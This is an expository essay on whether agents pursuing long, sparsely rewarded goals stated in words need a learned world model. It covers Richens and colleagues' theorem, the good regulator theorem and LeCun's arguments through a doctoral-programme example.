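# Do Long-Horizon Goals Stated in Words, with Sparse Feedback, Require a Learned World Model?

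## The question and the terms it turns on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by repeatedly acting on their surroundings and observing the results. The goal used to be a formula or a game score, but increasingly it is stated in words, and some of these goals take years to achieve. Suppose a university enrols an agent with the instruction "complete a four-year doctoral programme", and the agent's only feedback is a pass or a fail at the end.

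A learned predictor of what an agent's actions will bring about is usually called a world model. Researchers have argued for decades about whether agents need one, partly because the term is unclear. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in a Chinese feature by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, that it has become a label for whatever present AI systems lack. The word "require" causes nearly as much confusion but gets less attention.

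### The loop of agent and environment

At any moment the environment is in some state, which is everything about the university that affects what can happen next. The state includes the draft chapters on the agent's disk, the supervisor's patience, the rules on resubmission, and whether the hypothesis under test is true. The agent sees only some of this. At each step it receives an observation (an email, a column of measurements) and takes an action (reply, rerun the experiment, wait), and the state changes.

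The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Zhu writes it as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $t$ the step and $e$ the particular environment (here, this university). A rough chapter might have an 80% chance of drawing useful comments in a quiet week and a 20% chance in the week of a grant deadline. These probabilities are facts about the university, whether or not the agent knows them. A world model is the agent's learned approximation of them.

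A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In Zhu's notation it is $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of each action given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far and the goal $g$. Since $g$ is an input, the same policy can choose different actions for different goal sentences, which makes the agent goal-conditioned. This matters because an agent that ignored the sentence and always worked towards a doctorate would do well in the example but fail when asked to bake bread.

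Reward is a number that measures success at the goal, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, the $T$ steps between the start of the task and its outcome. The doctoral agent gets 0 at every step but the last, where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Only one term of the sum can differ from zero, so the expected total is just the chance of passing:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t,a_t)\right] = P(\text{pass} \mid \pi, g).$$

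This is an extreme case of sparse reward. An agent that acts every ten minutes, eight hours a day, 230 days a year, makes 44,160 choices in four years and gets one bit of information about them. Length can also be measured by goal depth, the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Coursework, qualifying exam, proposal, thesis and defence give a goal depth of five, however long they take.

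A pass does not reveal which of the 44,160 choices earned it. Working that out is credit assignment, and the standard tool for it is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. For the doctoral agent the value of a situation is the chance of passing from there. If the agent could see the whole state, the true values would satisfy

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, g) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

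The current chance of passing is the average of the chances one step later. So if a failed qualifying exam in year two cuts the estimate from 0.7 to 0.3, the exam provides feedback even though the reward is still zero. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, explains the same process with board games. In his example, a player finishes a game before learning whether the moves were good, and reinforcement learning then works backwards from the result to correct earlier estimates that were too high or too low.

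The transition function $p$ appears in that equation, but the agent can learn $V$ without learning $p$. After each step, it compares its new estimate with the one it made before the step, and adjusts the earlier one. Over many attempts, outcomes occur about as often as $p$ specifies, so the adjustments average over them correctly. This makes model-free learning (learning without an explicit world model) possible, and it is why Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, can look to value functions for the pursuit of distant rewards. However, until some attempt ends in a pass, a value function that learns from reward alone has no success to carry back to earlier steps.

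### What counts as a world model

A world model, as Yann LeCun defined it in a lecture at Brown University, is a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). An agent has an explicit world model if a separate learned component makes these predictions and the agent uses them to plan or to train its policy. The doctoral agent could use one to compare the predicted outcomes of "send the draft today" and "run one more experiment first" before acting, or to practise on thousands of imagined doctorates before starting the real one. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds carry small models of reality and of their own possible actions, and *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) traces the engineering version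 to optimal control in the 1950s.

An implicit world model is predictive information, without a component of its own, that an investigator can recover from a policy or from a network that nobody built to contain a predictor. Zhu gives a good reason to take this idea seriously. A policy gives the probability of an action in a context, a forward model gives the probability of what follows an action, and an inverse model gives the probability that a certain action lay behind an observed change. All three are conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations. A language model learns to predict the next word in text that describes people's actions and what happened afterwards, so the same training can teach it any of the three, depending on which part of the account it is predicting. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) goes further and proves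 that agents competent at enough different goals must encode a world model in their policy.

The loosest use of "world model" covers any internal representation of the present state. An agent may keep an excellent record of that state (chapter two drafted, supervisor abroad until May, ethics approval pending) and still not know what will happen if it submits chapter two anyway. A predictor needs some such record to start from, and the literature often conflates this record with the predictor. LeCun's own paper, for example, describes a world-model module that both fills in facts about the present state that perception has missed and predicts plausible future states. In his slides four years later, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he uses the term more strictly, for a predictor that takes an action as input and works on abstract representations, and he explicitly excludes digital twins, world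 simulators and video generators.

Others define a world model differently. Marcus, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, wants a store of explicit, structured facts about time, space, causality, people and objects that a reasoning program can look up, and he considers LeCun's networks an inadequate version of this. Zhu uses a broad definition that counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Under that definition, nearly any competent agent has a world model, and the question about the doctorate becomes too easy to be worth asking. The actual dispute is about predicting consequences, either in a separate component or somewhere inside the policy.

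### What counts as a requirement

Taken strictly, "require" means that no agent without a world model could pass. This is false for an explicit model. If the supervisor, the data and the examiners' behavior at a university never varied, an agent could earn the degree by following a fixed list of 44,160 actions. It would not need to predict anything or keep track of any state except its place in the list. Nobody could recover an implicit model of the university from the list either, because it contains one action per step and no information about what any other action would have done.

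If the supervisor goes on leave in year two, the list is useless, and the agent has to respond to what it sees. The more the circumstances and goals vary, the harder it is for a policy to work everywhere without containing information about how the university operates. So the answer even to the strict question depends on which kind of model is meant and how much variation the agent has to handle.

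A separate question is whether any agent could *learn* to pass in a feasible number of attempts without a world model. Suppose only twenty of the choices matter, and each has two options, one of which makes the agent fail. An agent that guesses will need on average about a million attempts at the doctorate ($2^{20}$) to pass once, or roughly four million years. A list of actions that passes is logically possible, but no one would find it by guessing. An agent with an accurate explicit model can make the million attempts in simulation. It can also train the model on richer feedback than the reward, because it can check a prediction against every email and measurement, while the reward stays at zero until the end.

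That is the best reason to expect long goals with sparse rewards to favour world models, but it doesn't show that such goals require them. An agent could avoid guessing blindly by imitating the records of people who earned doctorates, or by reading the graduate handbook. LeCun objects that present agents need either enormous numbers of examples to imitate or massive simulation. That is a fair objection, but the need for examples may be manageable where many already exist, as they do for doctorates.

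In the weakest, practical sense of "require", a world model helps, other things being equal. It might, for example, raise the chance of a pass from 60% to 70% or prevent a wasted year. That would be enough for most engineers, and much of the evidence people offer for stronger claims supports only this one.

### Brooks and LeCun

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the classic case against internal models in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). His slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot can find a chair by looking. Brooks built robots in layers, each of which linked sensing directly to action, with no central description of the room. He thought this design needed less computation. He also thought his colleagues had made an earlier mistake by inventing tidy formal models of the world and assuming that vision and the other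 senses would somehow supply them.

Brooks's position is easy to overstate. A later historical review with the same main title as his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him criticizing the demand for an objective model in which each thing in the world has its own tracked counterpart inside the agent. It also quotes his reply to critics who had accused him of wanting no representation at all. People mostly wrote the models he criticized by hand, and arguments against those models do not automatically apply to a neural network that learns to predict the consequences of its actions.

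Brooks's approach works fairly well for much of a doctorate. The agent can send its supervisor a paragraph and read the reply instead of predicting it. This works when an action takes little effort, can be undone, and produces a result quickly. It works badly for choosing a thesis topic, because the agent needs to know in the first month whether the topic will satisfy examiners in year four, and it can't observe that yet.

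LeCun's 2022 paper starts from that difficulty and describes an agent made up of modules. A perception module estimates the current state, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores those states, partly with a fixed measure of discomfort and partly with a critic that predicts future cost, which is a value function with the sign reversed. The actor revises the sequence to minimize the predicted cost, then carries out the first action or the first few. Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control.

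A step-by-step predictor that got each ten-minute step right 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, would have about a 1.2% chance of getting all 44,160 steps over four years right. LeCun proposes a hierarchy instead, in which upper levels predict further ahead and in less detail. His 2026 slides use the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris. The upper level plans in terms of distance to Paris and gives the lower level the sub-goal of reaching the airport, which the lower level turns into going down to the street and finding a taxi. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the same point in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, where he asks the reader to imagine planning a vacation as 800 million muscle activations. A useful model of a doctorate would predict that reviewers will want more data, but not how they will word their reports.

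The strength of LeCun's claim varies with the occasion. In 2022 he wrote only that the answer to why humans learn so efficiently "may lie" in world models. By April 2026 he was telling an audience at Brown University that acting without predicting the consequences is "a very bad way" to produce an action, and possibly dangerous. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he allowed that better language models could be one path to more intelligent systems, though "kind of a slow way". He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that prediction is "the only way" to build a reliable agentic system. These are claims about quality, speed and reliability, not logical necessity. He comes closest to claiming necessity in the feature by 蒋, where he doubts that a system unable to foresee the results of its actions should be called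 an agent, but that remark is about what the word "agent" means.

LeCun's examples also come mostly from the physical world, such as clearing a dinner table or learning to drive in twenty hours. IT之家 (2026), in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, reports that in Seoul in October he conceded that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. A doctorate in pure mathematics might fall largely within that concession, while one in marine biology might fall largely outside it. LeCun also chairs AMI Labs, a company that raised $1.03 billion to build world models. This does not make him wrong, and he held the view well before he had the company.

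He claims in the slides that agents built on language models map states to actions with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". This claim can be tested directly. If a policy can contain an implicit model, as Zhu suggests, an agent without a separate planning component may still be able to predict the effects of its actions.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Only a proof can establish strict necessity, and only for the agents and environments that satisfy its assumptions. *General agents contain world models* assumes that the agent observes the full state, which the doctoral agent does not. Refuting strict necessity is much easier, because one agent that reaches a long-horizon goal without an explicit model shows that the goal did not strictly need one.

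In a controlled experiment, researchers can train two agents on the same game, one with an explicit world model and one without, and compare how much experience each needs. If the agent with the model needs much less, that favours using a model, but it does not rule out a better model-free method that nobody has tried. The results also may not transfer to settings such as a university, where an agent cannot restart endlessly as it can in a game.

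Finding an implicit model requires looking inside the network. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier they train to identify some fact from the network's internal activity. If a probe can identify the result of an action before the action happens, the internal activity contains predictive information. To test whether the policy uses that information, researchers alter the activity and check whether the behaviour changes to match. A probe's failure to find the information is only weak evidence that it is absent, since the network may encode it in a form the probe cannot read.

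Observing working agents provides the evidence closest to the doctorate example, but also the hardest to interpret. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools in repeated steps. If it finishes a long job, that is evidence against the need for an explicit world model, but it does not show what the network has learned to predict. If it fails in week three, the cause may be a poor world model, lost notes, a broken tool or a misunderstood instruction.

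## The theorem that agents competent at many goals encode a model of their environment

The most direct attempt to prove that capable agents need world models is *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can ask a competent agent enough questions can work out the transition function of its environment from the answers. A later version of the paper adds a fourth author, Alexis Bellot, and replaces "need" in the title with "contain". Richens and colleagues also wrote at first that general agents *are* world models, but later changed that verb to "contain" too, which is the most accurate of the three.

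### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state. It is also deterministic, so it always makes the same choice when it has the same history and the same goal. (Later work relaxes the requirements of full observation and determinism.)

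Assumptions like these are standard in reinforcement learning, but most of them don't hold at a university. Supervisors change their minds over four years, and a candidate who has failed the final defence can't return to the first year. The assumptions fit a laboratory bench inside the university much better, because the agent can clean it, recalibrate the instrument and repeat the same chemical test under nearly the same conditions.

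A goal in the theorem specifies some acceptable states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into ordered sequences, whose length is the goal depth, $n$. "Run the assay now, get a usable result next, and eventually tell the supervisor" has depth three. Goals can also be joined with "or", and the combined goal is as deep as its deepest alternative. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, each of which must succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

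These goals are expressions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Richens and colleagues say that the class includes instruction following. That is plausible for "fetch the sample, then run the assay", but "write an original thesis" has no obvious formula. The theorem also assumes that the agent understands its goal, so it does not address how an agent works out which states would satisfy a sentence.

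The only thing the theorem assumes about the agent's ability is a limit on its failure rate, $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has to achieve it at least 54% of the time. The agent is therefore not penalized for a low success rate on a goal that is hard even for the best possible agent. The theorem makes no assumption about how engineers trained the agent, what kind of network it uses, or whether its preferences are consistent in the way economists usually require.

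### Theorem 1

Take an agent with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$, where $n$ is greater than 1. By Theorem 1, its policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose $P$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The error is then at most about 0.22 at $n = 11$ and 0.07 at $n = 101$. Even with $\delta = 0.9$, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error at $n = 101$ is at most about 0.20. Halving the error takes roughly four times the depth. For a near-optimal agent, a finer calculation gives an error on the order of $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$, which shrinks faster as $n$ grows.

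The bound depends on a goal's depth, however long the goal takes. For the doctorate, where $n = 5$, the bound with $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.3$ is 0.34, which allows any value from 0 to 0.64. An agent that repeats a ten-minute assay fifty times in one long day can face a goal of depth 101. Richens and colleagues use "long horizon" to mean tasks like the fifty assays.

The bound is also weak for rare events. If an assay has a 1% chance of ruining the instrument, then at $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ the permitted error is about 1.5 percentage points, more than the 1% chance itself. So the theorem doesn't rule out an agent whose policy treats the accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and take it to mean that agents with limited skill or limited depth need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. That seems right, although a rare accident may matter more in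 a long project than any common event.

### The proof as a series of bets

The proof gives a procedure for finding $P$ by setting the agent goals and observing its choices. Suppose the assay gives a usable result with probability 0.35, and an investigator who can see only the agent's choices wants to recover that number. The investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can open the notebook and then get usable results in at most $k$ of twenty runs, or email the supervisor and then get usable results in more than $k$ of them.

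The agent can't influence the chemistry. It has to complete all twenty runs either way, and it can always clean the bench and start the next one. Its only real decision is the opening action, which commits it to "at most $k$" or "more than $k$". The goal therefore amounts to a bet on the number of usable results, $X$, and the opening action shows which side the agent has taken.

The best possible chance of winning with "at most $k$" is the binomial probability

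$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{20}{r}\, 0.35^{\,r}\, 0.65^{\,20-r},$$

and "more than $k$" wins the rest of the time. The investigator starts with a low $k$ and raises it by one for each new question. When $k$ is 6, "at most 6" wins 41.7% of the time and "more than 6" wins 58.3%, so an optimal agent emails the supervisor. When $k$ is 7, "at most 7" wins 60.1% of the time, and the agent opens the notebook instead. It has switched at 7, the median number of usable results, and 7 divided by 20 is 0.35.

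The exact match is lucky, because an optimal agent would switch at 7 for any $P$ between about 0.33 and 0.38. More runs would narrow that range. Each run adds two sub-goals. The first is to return to a clean bench and run the assay, and the second is the outcome. The opening action adds one more, so twenty runs make a goal of depth 41. A goal with $N$ runs has depth $2N+1$, which explains the factor of 2 and the $n-1$ in the theorem.

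An imperfect agent may sometimes take the worse side, as long as its chance of winning is at least $1-\delta$ times the chance on the better side. With $\delta = 0.1$ it still has to switch at exactly 7, because the worse side's chances, 41.7% against 58.3% and 39.9% against 60.1%, are both below 90% of the better side's. With $\delta = 0.9$ it may switch anywhere from 4 to 10, so the investigator's estimate could range from 0.20 to 0.50. The general bound comes from Chebyshev's inequality, a crude limit on how far a random quantity strays from its average. It allows an error of 0.34 here, more than twice the true worst case.

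An agent that thought the assay was a coin toss would bet on "more than 9" when $k$ is 9. It would win about 12% of the time when it could have won 88% of the time, which is a failure rate of 0.86. Any agent with a lower failure rate on these bets must have a better estimate of the assay's odds than 50-50.

The investigator recovers the whole transition function by repeating the questions for every state, action and next state. The agent never has to run an assay, because its opening actions contain all the information. A binary search would reduce the questions for each transition from twenty to about five. But the number of transitions grows quickly with the number of states. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations to check, and nobody could list all the states of a university. Richens and colleagues hope that engineers will eventually extract models this way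 to check an agent's plans for safety, but say this will require more scalable algorithms.

The paper also calls the goals in the proof "simple", but they are simpler in English than in formal logic. Written out in full, the bet on twenty runs lists every acceptable order of successes and failures, and there are $2^{20}$ of these, just over a million. The paper offers a second procedure with goals that are easier to write down, such as "either twenty failures in a row or $k$ successes in a row". With $P = 0.35$, an optimal agent switches to the failures when $k$ reaches 9, and from this the procedure's formula estimates $P$ at about 0.36. However, even an optimal agent would achieve the goal with $k = 9$ only about once in 5,500 attempts, so an investigator would have to watch a great many attempts to measure any agent's failure rate on it.

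### Agents that look one step ahead

At $n = 1$ the formula in Theorem 1 divides by zero. This could mean that agents with such shallow goals don't need a model, or that the proof is too weak to find one. Richens and colleagues settle the question in Theorem 2. They prove that the policy of an optimal myopic agent, whose goals concern only the next state, puts no limit on any single transition probability beyond the fact that it lies between 0 and 1.

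Such an agent only needs to know which action gives the best chance of reaching its target. If one assay works more often than another, it runs that one, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choice therefore shows an investigator which assay is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Adding an "or" to the goal doesn't help, because "a usable result or a spoiled sample next" is just a larger target, and the agent doesn't have to choose between the two outcomes.

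The proof uses an extreme case, an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for every target, so every policy is optimal and the investigator can't learn the shared probabilities from the agent's choices. With a deeper goal, however, the agent has to commit to a count over many tries, and the investigator can infer the probability from that count.

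### The experiment

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random wandering, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then used the easier procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from each agent's choices. The table gives some of the mean errors reported in *General agents contain world models*.

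| Maximum goal depth in the questions | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For each group of agents, the researchers also found the greatest depth at which the average failure rate was at most 4%. The mean error fell roughly as that depth to the power −1/2, the same rate as in the theorem. The theorem guarantees nothing for these agents, because each one failed completely on some of the goals and so has $\delta = 1$. In this small environment, at least, being competent on average was enough for the error to fall at about that rate.

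According to the appendix, each agent in the experiment learned an explicit model from its record of wandering and planned with it, although the extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that an investigator can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model come to encode one, which is the more surprising part of the claim.

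This also probably explains why the errors in the table barely improve beyond a depth of 50. Deeper questions recover the agent's own estimates more precisely, including its mistakes, and only more experience can correct those mistakes. Richens and colleagues similarly prove that if an agent acts competently by the standards of its own beliefs, true or not, the procedure returns those beliefs. The procedure can also miss knowledge, since an agent with an excellent model and a poor planner will make bad bets.

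### The good regulator theorem

The idea that good control requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone designing a controller, and they expected their result to become the basis of a theoretical neurology. Harwood (2024) reports in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that more than 1,700 later works have cited the paper.

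In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter who has to hit pheasants that fly past at different angles in changing wind. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same few outcomes keep recurring. (By this measure a heating controller that holds a room at exactly 45 degrees does as well as one that holds it at 20.)

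All the responses an optimal regulator makes in a given state lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could make its outcomes less spread out by more often choosing the response whose outcome was already more common overall, so it wouldn't be optimal. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always makes the same response in a given state. Its behaviour is then a mapping from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby called a model of the system.

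By that definition, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it is a model of the room, although it predicts nothing. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved only that the regulator is deterministic. They add that the mapping could even assign the same response to every state. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex".

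Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is harsher and calls Conant and Ashby's perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. He points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, so a regulator that just repeated the state would count as a model. In his repaired version, the regulator receives information in two parts. It must decide what to keep from the first part before the second reveals which of many "games" it is playing, and it must store as little as possible. If the set of games is rich enough, an optimal regulator must keep the probability of each system state given the evidence, and nothing else.

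That is knowledge of a state, and it needn't include knowledge of what actions will do. But Wentworth's argument works for much the same reason as Theorem 1. An agent that might face any of a large set of tasks has to keep all the information those tasks could depend on, while an agent with a single fixed task can discard most of it. Conant and Ashby's set-up had only one task, which is a large part of why their notion of a model is so weak.

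Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take this as a sign that the 1970 result doesn't generalize easily. They instead show that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model of its environment. But such interpretations are too easy to make. Richens and colleagues note that one can assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem avoids this problem because the investigator recovers the environment's actual transition function, within a stated margin of error.

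### Is there a model-free path?

*General agents need world models*, by Richens and colleagues, concludes that there is "no model-free path to general agents". The paper's poster changes this to "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and its lay summary adds that there is "no capability without understanding". This last claim goes too far even by the paper's own results, which show that a myopic agent can be optimal without encoding a world model.

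The other two depend on what "model-free" means. Suppose an agent tries each assay bet many times and records which opening action wins more often. It ends up with a list that gives "email the supervisor" for every $k$ up to 6 and "open the notebook" from 7 onwards. An investigator can recover 0.35 from this list to within a few hundredths. But no part of the agent predicts the result of an assay, and the agent has no way to use the 0.35 for a different kind of goal. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

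So the theorem allows for capable model-free agents, if "model-free" means without an explicit world model. The paper even offers a guarantee that engineers can extract an accurate model from any sufficiently capable model-free agent, which would be pointless if no such agent could exist. The theorem does rule out broad competence without learning the transition probabilities in any form.

A list of answers works for twenty bets on one assay, but the full class of goals is far too large for any list, so a real agent would have to calculate its answers from something more compact. The transition function is an obvious candidate. A very general agent would therefore probably have something it could use as a model, though this argument is about efficient storage and is not part of the proof. Checking it requires examining the inside of trained networks, for instance with probes.

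Richens and colleagues also argue that their result removes a key motivation for model-free methods. They reason that if an agent has to learn a world model anyway, engineers might as well build one in and gain benefits such as planning and needing less experience. The theorem does rule out a general agent that avoids the difficulty of learning how its environment works. But engineers may still want to do without a separate predictor, because it takes computing power to run and a planner that relies on it inherits its errors. The theorem also doesn't compare the resources needed to learn a model explicitly with those needed to acquire one as a by-product of training on many goals. An engineer who prefers model-free methods could even find the theorem encouraging, since it suggests that enough varied training will produce the model without anyone having to design it.

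Another difficulty is that the theorem may describe few agents when goals are deep. Richens and colleagues infer that for any failure rate below 1, an agent that can handle deep enough goals must encode an arbitrarily accurate model. But Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent is deterministic and chooses its actions from the present state and goal alone, it will exceed any such failure rate at some depth. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does a recurring step 95% as well as possible will manage fifty of them in a row only about 8% as well. Theorem 1 still holds at any fixed depth, but as the depth grows without limit, only perfect agents of this kind still meet its condition.

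Lu and colleagues think real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly, and they prove a result for one transition at a time. If the agent's failure rate is below one half on a set of goals whose outcome depends only on that transition, then

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ this is about 0.03, less than half of what Theorem 1 allows. However, most of the 0.03 comes from the second term, which doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. Their procedure for certifying that an agent knows a transition also takes the true probability as an input and checks that it lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. This is useful for auditing an agent in an environment the auditor already understands, but it can't certify that the agent knows something the auditor doesn't.

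The original proof is local in the same way, because the estimate for each transition uses only the bets about that transition. If the doctoral agent bets well on everything an investigator could ask about its assay, its policy contains the probabilities of the assay's outcomes. This does not show whether the agent can predict its examiners. A university that gives the agent only the goal of earning a doctorate also never asks it to make any of these bets.

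## What the theory implies for a single goal, partial information and a changing world

The doctoral agent has only one goal, and it isn't obvious that a theorem about many goals applies to it. Under the definitions in *General agents contain world models*, "eventually hold the degree" is a single sub-goal, so its depth is one, however long the degree takes. The depth was five in the earlier calculation because the goal included the milestones, which are absent when the university asks only for the degree.

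Neither result covers the goal of earning a doctorate. The many-goals theorem gives no useful bound at depth one. The companion result shows that an agent can be optimal without encoding a model, but only when its goals concern the next step, and a doctorate takes many steps.

### Long goals can be shallow

In the kind of environment the theorem assumes, every state stays within reach and time never runs out, so an agent that chooses every action at random will eventually reach any given state with probability one. This agent is therefore optimal for "eventually hold the degree" and every other goal of that form, even though it contains no information about the university.

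A long horizon alone does not require an agent to know anything. A doctorate is hard because some mistakes are permanent, such as those that lead to expulsion, and because the candidate has to finish by a deadline. The theorem's environments have neither feature.

Putting the milestones back in would make the goal deeper, but it would still be one goal. The proof changes the goal slightly, from "at most 6" usable results to "at most 7", and compares the agent's choices to find where they switch, so it can't be applied to a single fixed goal.

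### What one optimal policy reveals

Suppose the university had only 20 possible states and 5 possible actions, and its odds never changed. An agent could then work from a table with 20 rows, each giving the action to take in one state. Such a table is better than a fixed list of actions because it copes with chance. If the qualifying exam goes badly, the agent looks up the row for a failed exam. It is a standard result in reinforcement learning that when the agent sees the whole state and later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones, some table of this kind does as well as any policy could. (If there is a deadline, the time remaining has to be part of the state.)

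Nothing in the table predicts anything. Still, whether a table is the best one depends on the university's odds, so an observer who knows that it is best can infer something about them. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much. They imagine an observer who knows the reward but has no idea how the environment works, and who then learns which policy is optimal. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the observer gains exactly

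$$I(\text{environment};\ \text{optimal policy}) = n \log_2 m \ \text{ bits},$$

where each bit halves the range of environments that are still possible.

The smallest case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose there are two states, "candidate" and "doctor", and two actions, "write" and "wait". The agent gets a reward for each step it spends as a doctor, and a doctor can lose the degree and become a candidate again. In either state, the best action is the one more likely to make the agent a doctor at the next step. If the optimal agent writes while it is a candidate, the observer learns that writing is more likely to work than waiting, which rules out half of all possible environments. The agent's choice as a doctor rules out half of the remainder. The observer therefore gains two bits, which matches the formula, $2 \log_2 2 = 2$. The observer still doesn't know how likely either action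 is to work, so writing could succeed 90% of the time or 2%.

For larger environments, Harwood and colleagues use a swapping argument. If one table is best in an environment, swapping the effects of the two actions wherever it disagrees with a rival table makes the rival best. Every table is therefore best in an equal share of all possible environments, ignoring exact ties, which are too rare to affect the calculation. There are $m^n$ tables, so learning which one is best leaves $1/m^n$ of the possible environments.

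With 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion tables, and the best one carries 46.4 bits. The observer would need 1,900 numbers to describe the environment completely, since each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 outcome probabilities that must add up to one, which leaves 19 free. The table therefore contains about a fortieth of a bit for each number. Richens and colleagues used an environment of the same size in their experiment and recovered the transition probabilities from questions about many goals with a mean error of about 0.03, which would be impossible from 46 bits.

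The amount is the same for every reward that varies across states and every horizon longer than one step, so a two-step task and a 44,160-step task both leave 46 bits in the table.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. The observer starts with a uniform prior, treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. (Any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled gives the same answer, and other priors can only lower the average.) No real observer of a university starts that way. Someone who already knows that submitting a thesis works better than discarding it learns nothing from seeing the agent submit. Ties are also common, since sending an email at 10:00 or at 10:10 usually makes no difference, and an observer learns little from a choice between equally good actions.

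The result also assumes that the policy is deterministic, memoryless and exactly optimal, and that the agent sees the full state. Harwood and colleagues leave the other cases to future work. They describe the result as a lower bound on the implicit world model that optimality requires, and make no claim about that model's form. For a single goal in a fixed environment, the policy only has to contain a ranking of actions. "World model" seems too generous a name for such a ranking, because it doesn't allow anyone to predict what an action will do.

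### Goals that arrive as sentences

An agent that could only pursue a doctorate might manage with a table. But the university's agent takes its goal as a sentence, so it is goal-conditioned, and its policy includes a response to every sentence it could receive. The university may never ask the agent to bet on its assay, but the many-goals theorem is about what the agent would do if asked. If it would bet well, its policy contains the assay's odds even while it pursues a doctorate.

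An agent may accept an instruction it cannot carry out, so the argument applies only to the extent that the agent is competent. The original theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that follows most instructions well but fails completely at a few.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that needs only a low average failure rate over the bets and allows the agent to choose at random. Taking the worse side of a bet loses little when the two sides are nearly equal and a lot when they are far apart, so an agent whose average loss is low must usually take the better side when the difference is large. Those choices are enough to estimate the odds. The permitted error has one part that shrinks as the bets involve more runs and another that depends on the average failure rate and doesn't shrink. With an average failure rate of 5%, the bound on the average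 error never falls below 0.05. This result is less precise than the original theorem, but it applies to agents that someone might actually build.

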